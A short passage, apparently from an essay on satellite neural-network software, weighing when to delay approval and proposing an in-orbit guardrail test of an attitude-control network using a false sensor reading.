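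The case for delay is strongest where a mistake can't be undone and a conventional program already does the job well enough. It is weak for an image filter that keeps every doubtful picture, where a long approval process would mainly waste radio time. For attitude control, developers could replace much of the argument with an experiment. While the satellite is in a stable orbit with a charged battery, they could give a neural network a false sensor reading, let the guardrail take control, and measure how far the satellite turns before it recovers.
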